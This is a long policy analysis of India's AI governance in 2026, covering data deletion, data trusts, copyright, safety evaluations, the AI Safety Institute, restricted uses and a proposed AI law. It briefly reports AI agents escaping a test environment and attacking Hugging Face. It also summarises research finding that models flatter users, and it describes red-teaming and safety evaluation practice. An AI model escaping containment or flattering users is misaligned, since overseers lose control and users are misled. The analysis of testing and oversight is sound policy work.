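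A more practical solution is for the developer to train its model on less sensitive data first and add users' conversations only at the end. It can then return to the saved earlier version and repeat only the last step. Regulators could require large companies to save such a version before they add sensitive data. Traceability would then be very useful, because the company would know which versions of the model the data had affected.

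The Economic Survey does not discuss whether deletion is feasible, but it lists retraining and suspension as alternatives. A company can immediately suspend a closed model that runs on its own servers. However, the Survey recommends open-weight models, and a company cannot suspend copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Regulators elsewhere have ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Those models were much smaller than frontier models, and few people depended on them. An Indian regulator would find it far harder to withdraw an assistant with 5 crore users.

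The DPDP Act also leaves open whether a developer must change a model it has already trained when a person withdraws consent. The company must erase her data, but the withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The developer could argue that it trained the model lawfully and only has to leave her data out of the next one.

### Privacy and trade

A mirrored copy gives thieves a second place to steal the data. It may also make the data easier for the state to obtain. Digital Policy Alert notes that under Rule 23 the government can demand specific information from companies, and section 17 of the Act lets it exempt security agencies from the law entirely. In 2017 the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right, so any intrusion needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. The government would have to explain why it needs a full copy when detailed records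 and a right to inspect samples might be enough.

The Economic Survey presents the copy as a tool of oversight but proposes no limits on who may open it. The company could encrypt the copy and release the key only when the Data Protection Board or a court ordered it to. A thief would then get nothing useful, and a ministry could not search the data without such an order.

Trade law is a smaller obstacle, and the economists do not address it beyond promising to keep data flows open. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a country must treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own in the sectors it has agreed to open, subject to any conditions it has listed. A mirror rule applied equally to Indian and foreign companies would be fairly easy to defend, since the agreement has an exception for measures that protect privacy. The lighter duties for developers of sovereign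 models are easier to challenge, because they favour Indian companies for economic reasons. The agreement's main rules on equal treatment do not cover government purchasing, so making contracts conditional on compliance carries less legal risk than a general duty. Many newer trade agreements between other countries ban requirements to store data locally, and a mirror rule would make it harder for India to accept such a clause.

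### Data trusts and licences for AI training

The contribution menu depends partly on data trusts, institutions that hold data and decide who may use it and for what. In July 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government was considering a pilot at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad, an idea that came from industry, according to IANS's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). Each trust would securely store Indian datasets for one sector and make them available to start-ups, researchers and companies under clear conditions.

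The economists want large companies to give data to such trusts, but the report on the minister's plan does not identify who would supply it. A hospital might share scans with a trust that could refuse an insurer's request, but not with one that had to serve every company. If public bodies supply the data, people will have less control over it, because section 17 exempts the state from having to erase personal data on request.

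The commerce ministry has been working on a separate payment for training data. In December 2025, its industry department published the first part of a working paper on generative AI and copyright. CADE Project's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy* describes the plan, which would let AI companies train on publicly available copyrighted works without asking the owners, who could not refuse. Once a company commercialised its model, it would owe the owners royalties, which a committee would set as a share of the company's global revenue.

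The Delhi High Court has since taken a different direction. On July 24, 2026, it refused to grant the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI, which had trained its models on ANI's articles. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision to consider whether such training infringes copyright. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Justice Amit Bansal made a preliminary finding that OpenAI's training fell within an existing exception in copyright law. The judge also thought an injunction would harm Indian developers and ChatGPT's millions of Indian users.

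The court reasoned in part that developers could not afford to buy licences from many different owners. This is a weak argument against the commerce ministry's plan, which would replace those negotiations with one compulsory licence. But if training is already legal without a licence, Parliament would probably have to change the law before companies had to pay. The ruling is provisional and concerns one company's conduct, so a later judgment could reach the opposite conclusion.

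The second part of the working paper was due by February 2026. The committee had still not prepared it in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

If both plans went ahead, a developer might have to pay twice for the same training run. Suppose the foreign developer earns Rs 1 lakh crore (Rs 1 trillion) worldwide. A copyright royalty of 0.1% of that would cost it Rs 100 crore, or 5% of its Indian revenue. The finance ministry's menu would add Rs 20 crore if the contribution were set at 1% of Indian revenue. The two ministries would need to agree on a combined charge, but the commerce ministry has no seat on the AIGEG.

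## Safety testing and prohibited uses

The finance ministry's economists advise India to leave binding AI rules until last, but they do not want it to postpone safety. In paragraphs 14.81 to 14.89 of the Economic Survey 2025-26, they compare AI to nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, and conclude that India needs institutions that constrain it as well as ones that promote it. They want:

- continual safety evaluations of AI models, with publication of the results as a "non-negotiable condition"
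- regular scenario tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
- robust protection for whistle-blowers, because only insiders may know about hazardous uses
- strict limits on uses such as predictive policing, facial recognition, inferring emotions and classifying people by their behaviour or personality.

Much of this work would go to the AI Safety Institute. The Survey supports publication mainly because AI companies know far more about their models than users do.

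### What AI Lab Watch found

The Survey cites AI Lab Watch, which it describes as an independent organisation, for the claim that large companies conceal how they test their models and draw dubious conclusions from the results. AI Lab Watch was a website run by one person, Stein-Perlman, who made this criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). Stein-Perlman had stopped maintaining the site by September 2025, four months before the Survey appeared.

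Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies published results without explaining why they showed that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it still judged the model below its threshold for high risk. He also thought that companies' tests understated what their models could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored a Claude model at 0.21, while the outside evaluator METR scored the same model at 0.51. Google DeepMind's score on another test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it gave its model several attempts.

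The number of attempts matters because a person misusing a model can keep trying. If a model succeeds 15% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.85^10).

This criticism supports rules on how companies test and report more than it supports publication alone, because a company could publish every score and still leave readers unable to interpret them. A useful rule would require companies to state in advance which results would count as dangerous, and to disclose how many attempts and which tools the model had. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should also report tests from before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests are especially relevant to the open-weight models that the economists recommend, because anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove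 its safeguards.

The Economic Survey leaves out Stein-Perlman's doubts about the value of evaluations. He did not expect the results to affect companies' decisions much, and he was not convinced that they helped governments. Publishing results makes a difference only if somebody can act on a bad one.

### The sycophancy study

The economists also worry about harm from ordinary use. They cite *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about AI models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. It reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a fuller version under the same title in *Science* in March, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all.

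The researchers first gave 11 AI models three kinds of text and counted how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Text | Number | How often models endorsed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 48% more than people, who did so 39% of the time |
| Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% of cases |
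| Statements about harmful acts, such as deception | 6,560 | 47% of cases |

According to the published version, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since 48, 51 and 47 average about 49. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers chose only posts the forum had condemned. The 51% is therefore a good measure of how often models excuse bad behaviour, but it exaggerates the difference between models and people in general.

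In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to want to use the model again. The effects on judgement were larger when participants only imagined a conflict.

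The economists summarise the study fairly, but it measured intentions after a single conversation. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English, so people in India who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with their in-laws may react differently. The study also had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving replies.

Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much, which is a problem for regulators who rely on labels. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of such behaviour before a model's release. The AI Safety Institute could repeat the experiment in Hindi or Tamil fairly cheaply, since it needs only a chatbot and volunteers.

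### AI and biology

The Economic Survey suggests in paragraph 14.84 that AI could, in principle, let a motivated person with no formal training engineer a pathogen. It cites no study of how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory. Three weeks after the Survey appeared, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a large trial of this question.

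The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete biology tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The developers' safety filters were off, so blocked answers probably do not explain the result.

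The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 had not removed the need for practical skill. But so few people finished the tasks that the trial could not rule out AI doubling the success rate, and the AI group tended to get further. The models tested are also well over a year old, and today's are far more capable. The economists stated the danger more confidently than the evidence supported, but they have a good case for repeating such tests as models improve.

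### From analysis to testing

Under MeitY's AI Governance Guidelines, the institute would analyse emerging risks, look for gaps in the law and run training programmes. The Economic Survey proposes that it add structured scenario tests and red-teaming in the medium term (paragraph 14.94).

The institute might, for example, test whether a bank's AI assistant will reveal a customer's balance to a relative posing as the customer. Testers would write many versions of the request, run them, count the failures, and repeat the test after the bank had fixed the assistant. If the assistant fails once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 300 attempts has only a 26% chance of finding the problem, while a test of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Running 3,000 attempts in each of India's 22 officially recognised languages would take 66,000 attempts for this scenario alone. Software can generate most of the requests, but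 speakers of each language would have to check that the wording sounds natural.

Agents are harder to test safely. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An institute testing similar agents would need better isolation than OpenAI had.

The economists therefore sensibly recommend working with the UK's AI Security Institute and with the United States, whose standards agency, NIST, has a framework for managing AI risks. They hope for joint evaluations of high-risk models and shared computing. In return, India could offer tests in its own languages. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured said that tests for India should also cover regional accents, gender, caste, religion and economic differences. Few foreign testers could cover these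 differences well on their own.

However, partnership would not give India legal power over developers. The British and American institutes get early access to frontier models mainly through voluntary agreements, and a company that shares a model with the British institute in confidence has no duty to share the test results with India.

### The power to make a foreign developer publish

The AI Safety Institute cannot require anyone to publish information. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* give it a technical role and leave enforcement to sector regulators, but a general-purpose assistant used for homework, legal questions and medical advice has no single sector regulator. The *Guidelines* also favour starting with voluntary measures, some of which could become mandatory as the industry matures.

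| Possible route | What it could achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on public contracts and datasets | Publication by developers that want access | Other developers can refuse |
| Rules for banks, insurers and other regulated users of AI | Pressure from Indian customers on the developer | Does not cover assistants that people use directly |
| Orders from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency | Information about security incidents | Covers only cybersecurity |
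| Audits under the DPDP Act | Checks on how large companies handle personal data | Covers few other safety risks |
| A new statute | Publication by any company that serves Indian users | Hard to enforce against a company with no business in India |

The second route is probably the quickest. The Reserve Bank could tell banks to use only models whose developers publish adequate safety evaluations. Foreign developers that wanted Indian banks as customers would then have to publish them.

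A general duty would need a statute, such as the AI law the government is now considering. The statute would have to define which models it covers, apply to companies abroad that serve people in India, and set penalties. It would also have to let the institute choose the tests and see unpublished results. Padmanabhuni goes further and wants a regulator "with actual teeth", able to investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release.

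Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India mostly uses models others have trained, so a blanket law could burden start-ups. He would keep rules for developers voluntary for now, but set binding rules for those who use AI in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. This approach works well for decisions about individuals. It works less well for sycophancy or help with hacking, because the company that trained the model has most of the relevant information and can fix the problem for everyone at once.

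Publishing test results in full can also be dangerous, since a detailed report on a hacking test might help hackers. A regulator could instead see the full results while the public gets a summary. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a similar idea that Carly Tryens wrote about for the audit group AVERI, in which secure technical arrangements let auditors examine a model without the company sharing everything. AVERI took no payment for its audit work with Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. An Indian audit scheme would need a similar rule, or public funding, to keep auditors independent.

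India can get some of this information without legislating. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. An Indian law would add the most by covering subjects these summaries leave out, such as sycophancy and failures in Indian languages.

Whistle-blowers need a statute more urgently. Parliament passed the Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014, but more than a decade later the government had not brought it into force, and it covers only wrongdoing by public servants. An engineer who revealed that a private company had hidden a bad test result would have little protection against dismissal. The Survey takes its recommendation to protect whistle-blowers from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology. It also cites Yoshua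 Bengio, who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe. People who hold either view have reason to want insiders to report problems.

### The institute and the New Delhi summit

The government announced the AI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities, research institutes and companies carry out projects for a hub that the IndiaAI Mission incubates. In October 2026, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 projects were in place and that more would follow once the institute was formally established, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Twenty months after the announcement, the institute was still mainly a network of projects on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and removing data from trained models.

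No public figure is known for the institute's budget or staff. The IndiaAI Mission's original plan set aside about Rs 20 crore for safe and trusted AI over five years, or 0.2% of the total. Britain gave its equivalent institute £100 million at the start, more than 50 times as much. The mission as a whole has also spent more slowly than planned. The government cut its 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore and allotted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

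The institute is not known to have published an evaluation of a frontier model, and there is no public record of a joint test with Britain or the United States. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and India could build one without a frontier model or a new law.

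In February 2026, more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The declaration included secure and trustworthy AI as one of its seven themes and backed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice. Several leading AI companies also promised to improve their evaluations in different languages and cultural settings, and to share anonymised findings on how people use AI. These promises suit India's needs, but they are voluntary. The companies did not accept a general duty to publish safety evaluations, which the Economic Survey had called non-negotiable three weeks earlier.

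Events have since made some officials more willing to regulate. Shrivastava said AI safety urgently needed proper regulation, citing the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, Business Standard reported. He also wanted India to help make the rules, after the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. India would have more influence in such talks if it had its own test results to share.

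### The list of restricted uses

Paragraph 14.88 of the Economic Survey 2025–26 lists uses of AI that it describes as likely to do harm whether a company or the state is responsible. The EU AI Act prohibits similar uses, but its prohibitions are much narrower.

| Use on the economists' list | What the EU AI Act prohibits |
|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
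| Facial recognition | Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping; live recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerabilities | Exploiting age, disability or social and economic hardship in ways likely to cause significant harm |
| Inferring emotions | Doing so at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Classifying people by behaviour or personality | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |

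Without such definitions, the Indian list would cover far too much. A phone that unlocks with its owner's face uses facial recognition, and a bank that checks whether a borrower repaid earlier loans classifies that person by behaviour. The list is presumably not meant to ban either, but the Economic Survey does not explain where the limits should be.

Indian police already use facial recognition widely. Delhi's force has had it since 2018. In March 2020 the home minister told Parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people involved in that year's Delhi riots, partly from driving licence and voter card photographs. In 2022 the Delhi police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, that they treated a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. No Indian statute specifically covers police use of the technology, and the DPDP Act exempts the investigation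 of crimes from most of its duties.

Limiting the size of watchlists could prevent many wrongful stops without a complete ban on facial recognition. Suppose cameras at a railway station scan 1 lakh (100,000) people a day and compare each face with a watchlist of 1,000 suspects. If one comparison in a million produces a false match, the system will raise 100 false alerts a day. If five suspects pass through and the system spots four of them, only 4 of its 104 alerts, or about 4%, will be correct. Cutting the watchlist to the ten most dangerous suspects would reduce false alerts to about one a day.

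Without a statute, the "non-negotiable" limits are largely just advice for private companies, because the government needs a law to forbid a business activity. It has more power over its own agencies. It could order central agencies to stop using a system immediately, and the IndiaAI Mission could refuse to fund prohibited uses. But most police forces answer to state governments, which could ignore an instruction from Delhi. The courts can also intervene, since the 2017 judgment on privacy requires a legal basis for government intrusions on privacy, but a case can take years.

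So far the central government has not applied the list even to its own projects. Two teams from the IndiaAI Mission's face authentication challenge have begun deploying their systems at the Union Public Service Commission, which recruits senior civil servants, according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI-driven governance through collaboration and innovation*. The systems are meant to catch impostors and people who apply more than once. This is a far milder use than scanning a crowd, but the economists' list makes no exception for it. The AI Safety Institute, which the same mission incubates, could begin by testing these systems and publishing their error rates, without a new law or a foreign company's consent.

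## India's move towards an AI law during 2026

When the finance ministry's economists advised leaving binding AI rules until last, the IT ministry held much the same view. On December 19, 2025, six weeks before the Economic Survey appeared, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that it could rely on existing laws and sector regulators and saw no need yet for a single law covering all sectors. Ten months later, the IT minister said the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

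### From existing law to a promised statute

The first sign of a change came in late April, when officials familiar with the AIGEG, the coordinating group the government had formed on April 13, told Aryan that the group would push for a unified legal framework. The framework would cover developers of chatbots and of large and small models, and apply to any company offering AI services in India. One official argued that India had rules for internet companies but that AI presented different problems.

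The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, made the change public on June 11 in an interview with the Press Trust of India. He said the country needed a new law because the world of AI was very different from the one in which Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000, Nadkarni reported. On June 23, अंशु (2026) wrote in Business Standard's Hindi edition that a bill might reach Parliament before the end of the year. The bill would give the central government legal power to hold someone accountable when an AI tool or service broke the rules.

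On July 3, eight months after stressing the use of existing legislation, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said that it had been adequate so far but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He added that his officials could prepare a draft, but he could not comment on when a law would come out. On July 9 he said that MeitY would start consulting interested groups and drafting the law.

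Three months later, MeitY had published nothing. On October 8, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would focus on safety and also cover skills, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He called for a "techno-legal solution", a combination of law and technical measures, and expected industry to take main responsibility for dealing with the risks. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of India's regulatory framework for AI.

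On October 23 Vaishnaw went further and told a conference in New Delhi that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). By then he was promising the consultation paper only "in coming weeks". He said banking, insurance, manufacturing and other services were adopting AI quickly, but he proposed no duties for any of them.

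The original deadline passed on November 8. On December 6, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had delayed the paper, citing developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper linked the timing to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. MeitY has not publicly said that this discovery caused the delay.

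A bill in 2026 is now very unlikely. After publishing the paper, MeitY would still have to collect comments, write a bill and get the cabinet's approval before Parliament could debate it.

### The synthetic-media rules

The government regulated deepfakes without a new Act by amending the Information Technology Rules, which are subordinate legislation under the Information Technology Act of 2000. MeitY published draft amendments on October 22, 2025 and the final version on February 10, 2026. They took effect on February 20.

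The rules apply to "synthetically generated information", according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide. The term covers audio, images and video that someone has created or altered by computer and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. It leaves out routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and good-faith educational or design work. The main duties are:

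- Services that help people make or share synthetic media must take reasonable technical measures against unlawful material. They must also label synthetic media prominently and make it possible to identify the service that produced it.
- Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and add any label before publication.
- Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a government or court order, down from 36 hours. The limit is two hours for certain sensitive material, including some deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent.

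A platform that fails in these duties can lose its immunity for what its users post and then be sued or prosecuted over it.

Checking users' answers is probably the hardest duty to carry out well. Suppose people upload 1 crore (10 million) videos to a platform each day and 2% of them are synthetic. If the platform's detector recognises 90% of the synthetic videos but also flags 1% of the genuine ones, it will label 1.8 lakh videos correctly and 98,000 wrongly, so about 35% of its labels will be false. A less sensitive detector would flag fewer genuine videos but miss more deepfakes.

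MeitY soon proposed stricter rules. Under a draft of March 30, revised on April 21, labels would have to stay visible throughout a video. Platforms would also have to follow the ministry's written advisories, directions and codes of practice or risk losing their immunity. Each advisory would have to state its legal basis and the companies it covered. The proposal was still a draft on July 1.

The clause on advisories could matter more than the labels. When MeitY demanded in March 2024 that companies seek permission for certain AI models, they could treat the demand as advice of doubtful legal force. Under the draft, a platform that ignored a similar demand could lose its immunity. Platforms would have some protection, because the ministry would have to state a legal basis for the demand and the Information Technology Act does not clearly allow it to license AI models.

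MeitY has already used the threat of losing immunity to influence a product before its release. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on June 29, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to regulatory action and asked it to hold back the Indian launch. Nadkarni reported that the episode raised questions about whether the immunity rules had become a way of approving products in advance. If the ministry used the same method on AI tools, it could impose duties long before Parliament voted on them.

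### The parliamentary committee's report

On March 30, members of both houses presented *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The committee had held five hearings with ministries over a year. It urged MeitY to speed up its draft rules on synthetic media, although the final rules had been in force for five weeks when members adopted the report. In many of its other recommendations, the committee asked only for progress reports.

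The committee favoured safeguards proportionate to different AI systems and uses, along with stringent monitoring. This is close to the economists' preference for obligations that vary by scale and sector. But the committee also hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act. The home ministry had said that this Act was still being prepared, and that it would replace the Information Technology Act and provide a new central legal framework for AI.

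Home ministry officials testified in June 2025, so this description may have been nine months old when the committee published it. Even so, part of the government seems to have expected AI legislation well before the minister's interview in June 2026. Nadkarni suggests that the promised AI law could become part of this older plan to replace the Act.

Any AI law would also have to settle a disagreement over predictive policing. In its evidence to the committee, the home ministry listed predictive policing, real-time surveillance and behavioural analysis among the ways AI helps the police, and the committee praised the ministry's use of AI. Two months earlier, the finance ministry's economists had put predictive policing on their list of uses to restrict. The committee did not discuss the conflict in its recommendations on policing, and the government is free to reject its advice.

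### What changed officials' minds

In June, Vaishnaw gave the age of the Information Technology Act as the reason for a new law. But the Act was already 25 years old in December 2025, when the government still thought it could rely on existing law. The Act's age may justify replacing it, but does not explain why the government changed its position within six months.

Krishnan said that existing law had dealt with the first problems but the risks were evolving, according to Kumar (2026) in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. This explanation fits the timing better, though it does not identify a particular event. In October Vaishnaw spoke of a threshold but gave no measure of it, and EconoTimes noted that he did not say what had prompted the change.

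Sudeep Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission was more specific in October, when he pointed to the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's Mythos model. The attack happened in July, so it may have strengthened the case for a law but cannot have caused the minister's first announcement in June.

Mythos is a more plausible cause. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April because of its hacking ability, and Indian regulators reacted quickly. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory on frontier AI that month. On May 5 the securities regulator, SEBI, named Mythos in an advisory and set up a task force. On June 5 Swaminathan Janakiraman, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, said that the central bank and a wider forum of regulators were occupied with models of this class. Vaishnaw gave his interview six days later.

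This order of events suggests that cyber risk influenced the decision, but no official is on record saying that Mythos led the government to choose a new statute. The officials who spoke to Aryan in April mainly wanted to hold AI companies accountable, and Vaishnaw featured deepfakes prominently in his October speech. Deepfakes were already a familiar problem when the government said it needed no general AI law.

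Evidence of growing harm within India is also less clear than the word "threshold" implies. Nadkarni cites IBM's finding that the average cost of a data breach at an Indian organisation rose 15.9% in a year to Rs 25.5 crore, and that 26% of malicious breaches were "AI-generated". The figures show a serious problem, but not how much of the extra cost came from AI or whether a new law would have prevented it.

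### When to legislate

Vaishnaw now argues that India should legislate because the risks are already high enough. A better argument for acting soon came from a parliamentary question in July. Manish Tewari, an opposition member, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries and therefore qualify for immunity. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that the answer depends on the service, what the AI system does and the relevant provisions.

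A company that receives this answer cannot know in advance whether it is liable for a chatbot's false accusation against a real person. MeitY can use rules to change intermediaries' duties, but not to widen the Act's definition of an intermediary. That leaves Parliament to amend the Act or the courts to settle the question over several years.

India's experience with data protection is also a reason to start early. Most duties under the DPDP Act will begin in May 2027, 45 months after Parliament passed it. If an AI law passed in August 2027 and took as long to come into effect, companies would not have to comply until May 2031.

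The best reply to Vaishnaw is that Parliament can move fast when the government wants it to. In August 2025 it passed MeitY's bill banning online money games within two days of its introduction. The government could therefore hold back an AI bill until it had better evidence. But passing a bill in two days leaves little time to find mistakes, and a hurried response to a crisis could give India a law it later regrets. Consulting now would be safer, even if Parliament votes later.

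Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X would limit binding rules to sensitive uses of AI for now. Sector regulators had already done a lot by early July.

| Measure | Date | Main content | Status in early July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEBI's amended regulations | February 2025 | Securities firms answer for the output of AI they use, even if they bought it | In force |
| Reserve Bank directive | Early June 2026 | Banks must submit board-approved assessments of frontier-AI cyber risks by June 30 | Issued; deadline passed |
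| Supreme Court regulations on AI in courts | June 3, 2026 | No AI rulings or sentences, and no risk scores for bail; yearly audits | Draft |
| Reserve Bank guidance on model risk | June 24, 2026 | Lenders manage the risks of AI models, including those of outside suppliers | Draft |
| CERT-In blueprint on AI-assisted attacks | May 25, 2026 | Organisations fix critical flaws within hours and keep an inventory of their AI | Advice |

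The Reserve Bank's directive is the best argument for this approach. The central bank gave lenders less than a month to assess a new danger, while MeitY had longer to produce a consultation paper and missed the deadline. The Supreme Court's draft is also more precise than the economists' list of harmful uses, since it names specific decisions that AI must not make.

But much of the activity is not binding. AZB & Partners' tracker, updated on July 1, lists only two of its 18 entries as "in force": SEBI's regulations and the rules on synthetic media. (The tracker does not include the Reserve Bank's directive.) There are also gaps in supervision. Credit and insurance have strong regulators, but no regulator supervises how private employers choose staff, another use of AI for which Mangalwedhe wants binding rules. Giving job applicants the protection he proposes against unfair rejection by an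 AI system would probably require a new statute.

The case for waiting comes from Ravindran's committee, which preferred targeted amendments to a separate law when it wrote the AI Governance Guidelines. Courts have since provided some support for its view by applying older law to new harms:

- On April 21 the Delhi High Court stopped people from using AI tools and deepfakes to exploit the image and voice of the film star Allu Arjun.
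- On July 1 it ordered the removal of five posts that targeted the politician Raghav Chadha with manipulated media.
- On July 2 the Madras High Court told police to investigate the circulation of altered images of an Indian woman living in Singapore.
- On August 5 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely linked the minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to wrongdoing.

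Nadkarni thinks judges are growing more comfortable using existing law in this way. However, three of the four cases protected a film star or a national politician, people who can afford lawyers and attract attention. In the Gadkari case, the judges asked why platforms had no effective process for removing clearly abusive material without a lawsuit. The February rules were meant to provide such a process, so better enforcement might help victims more than another Act.

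MeitY's explanation for the delay could also be an argument for waiting. If AI changes too quickly for the ministry to finish a consultation paper, a detailed statute would soon be out of date. But each new model will bring new capabilities, so the same argument could justify delay indefinitely. A short Act could avoid this problem. It could set out who is liable, give a public body the power to demand tests and incident reports, and leave technical limits to rules that ministries can revise. Ravindran's committee could accept much of this as a targeted amendment, and the change would give Vaishnaw legal powers that existing law does not provide.

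### What other countries' timing shows

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, before the technical standards that would help companies comply were ready. Bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The main duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the standards were late, so the EU postponed these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

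The delay supports the economists' warning about writing detailed obligations too soon. Companies prepared for a deadline that the EU then postponed, and people who face unfair decisions by high-risk systems will wait at least 16 months longer for protection. But the EU could change the timetable, and the law's bans and its duties on general-purpose models did not depend on the late standards. The EU's experience is a better argument for introducing a law in stages than for having no law.

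South Korea chose lighter penalties in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, a week before India's Survey appeared and 13 months after the National Assembly passed it. The Act requires companies to tell users about generative AI and to manage risks in "high-impact" fields such as health care and lending. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

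The fine is trivial for a large company, so the Korean law may not change much at first. But the government has time to find out which duties are unclear before it punishes anyone, and the local representative gives officials someone to question. India could easily copy that part. It is too early to judge the law's effect on safety or start-ups, because the government has not yet enforced it with fines.

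The United States has relied on voluntary commitments at the federal level. AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3 the White House said six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

This is much faster than a statute, but a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord. The American government also has influence that India lacks, because all six companies are American. Indian officials could ask to see the auditors' findings, but a company would have little reason to share them unless it wanted Indian contracts or feared an Indian law.

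### How the promised law fits the Survey's order

The Economic Survey 2025-26 says India should move from the first phase to codified obligations only once coordination is working and early experiments have produced evidence. Sixteen days after the AIGEG was formed, Aryan reported that officials wanted a unified legal framework, and Vaishnaw called for a law 43 days after that. The AIGEG had published no evidence from experiments by then, so the timing of the turn to legislation broke the Survey's sequence.

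The binding measures already in force fit the plan much better. The synthetic-media rules and the Reserve Bank's directive deal with particular dangers, and existing authorities issued both under powers they already had. The Economic Survey allowed for early obligations where risks are most pronounced. The labelling rule stretches this exception, since it covers harmless but realistic videos as well as fraud, but MeitY can amend it without going to Parliament.

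The effect of the promised law depends on its contents.

| Possible law | Relation to the Survey's plan |
|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports for developers of the most capable models | Fits the exception for high risks |
| Duties that vary by company size and sector, with existing regulators in charge | Compresses the order, because a medium-term step comes early |
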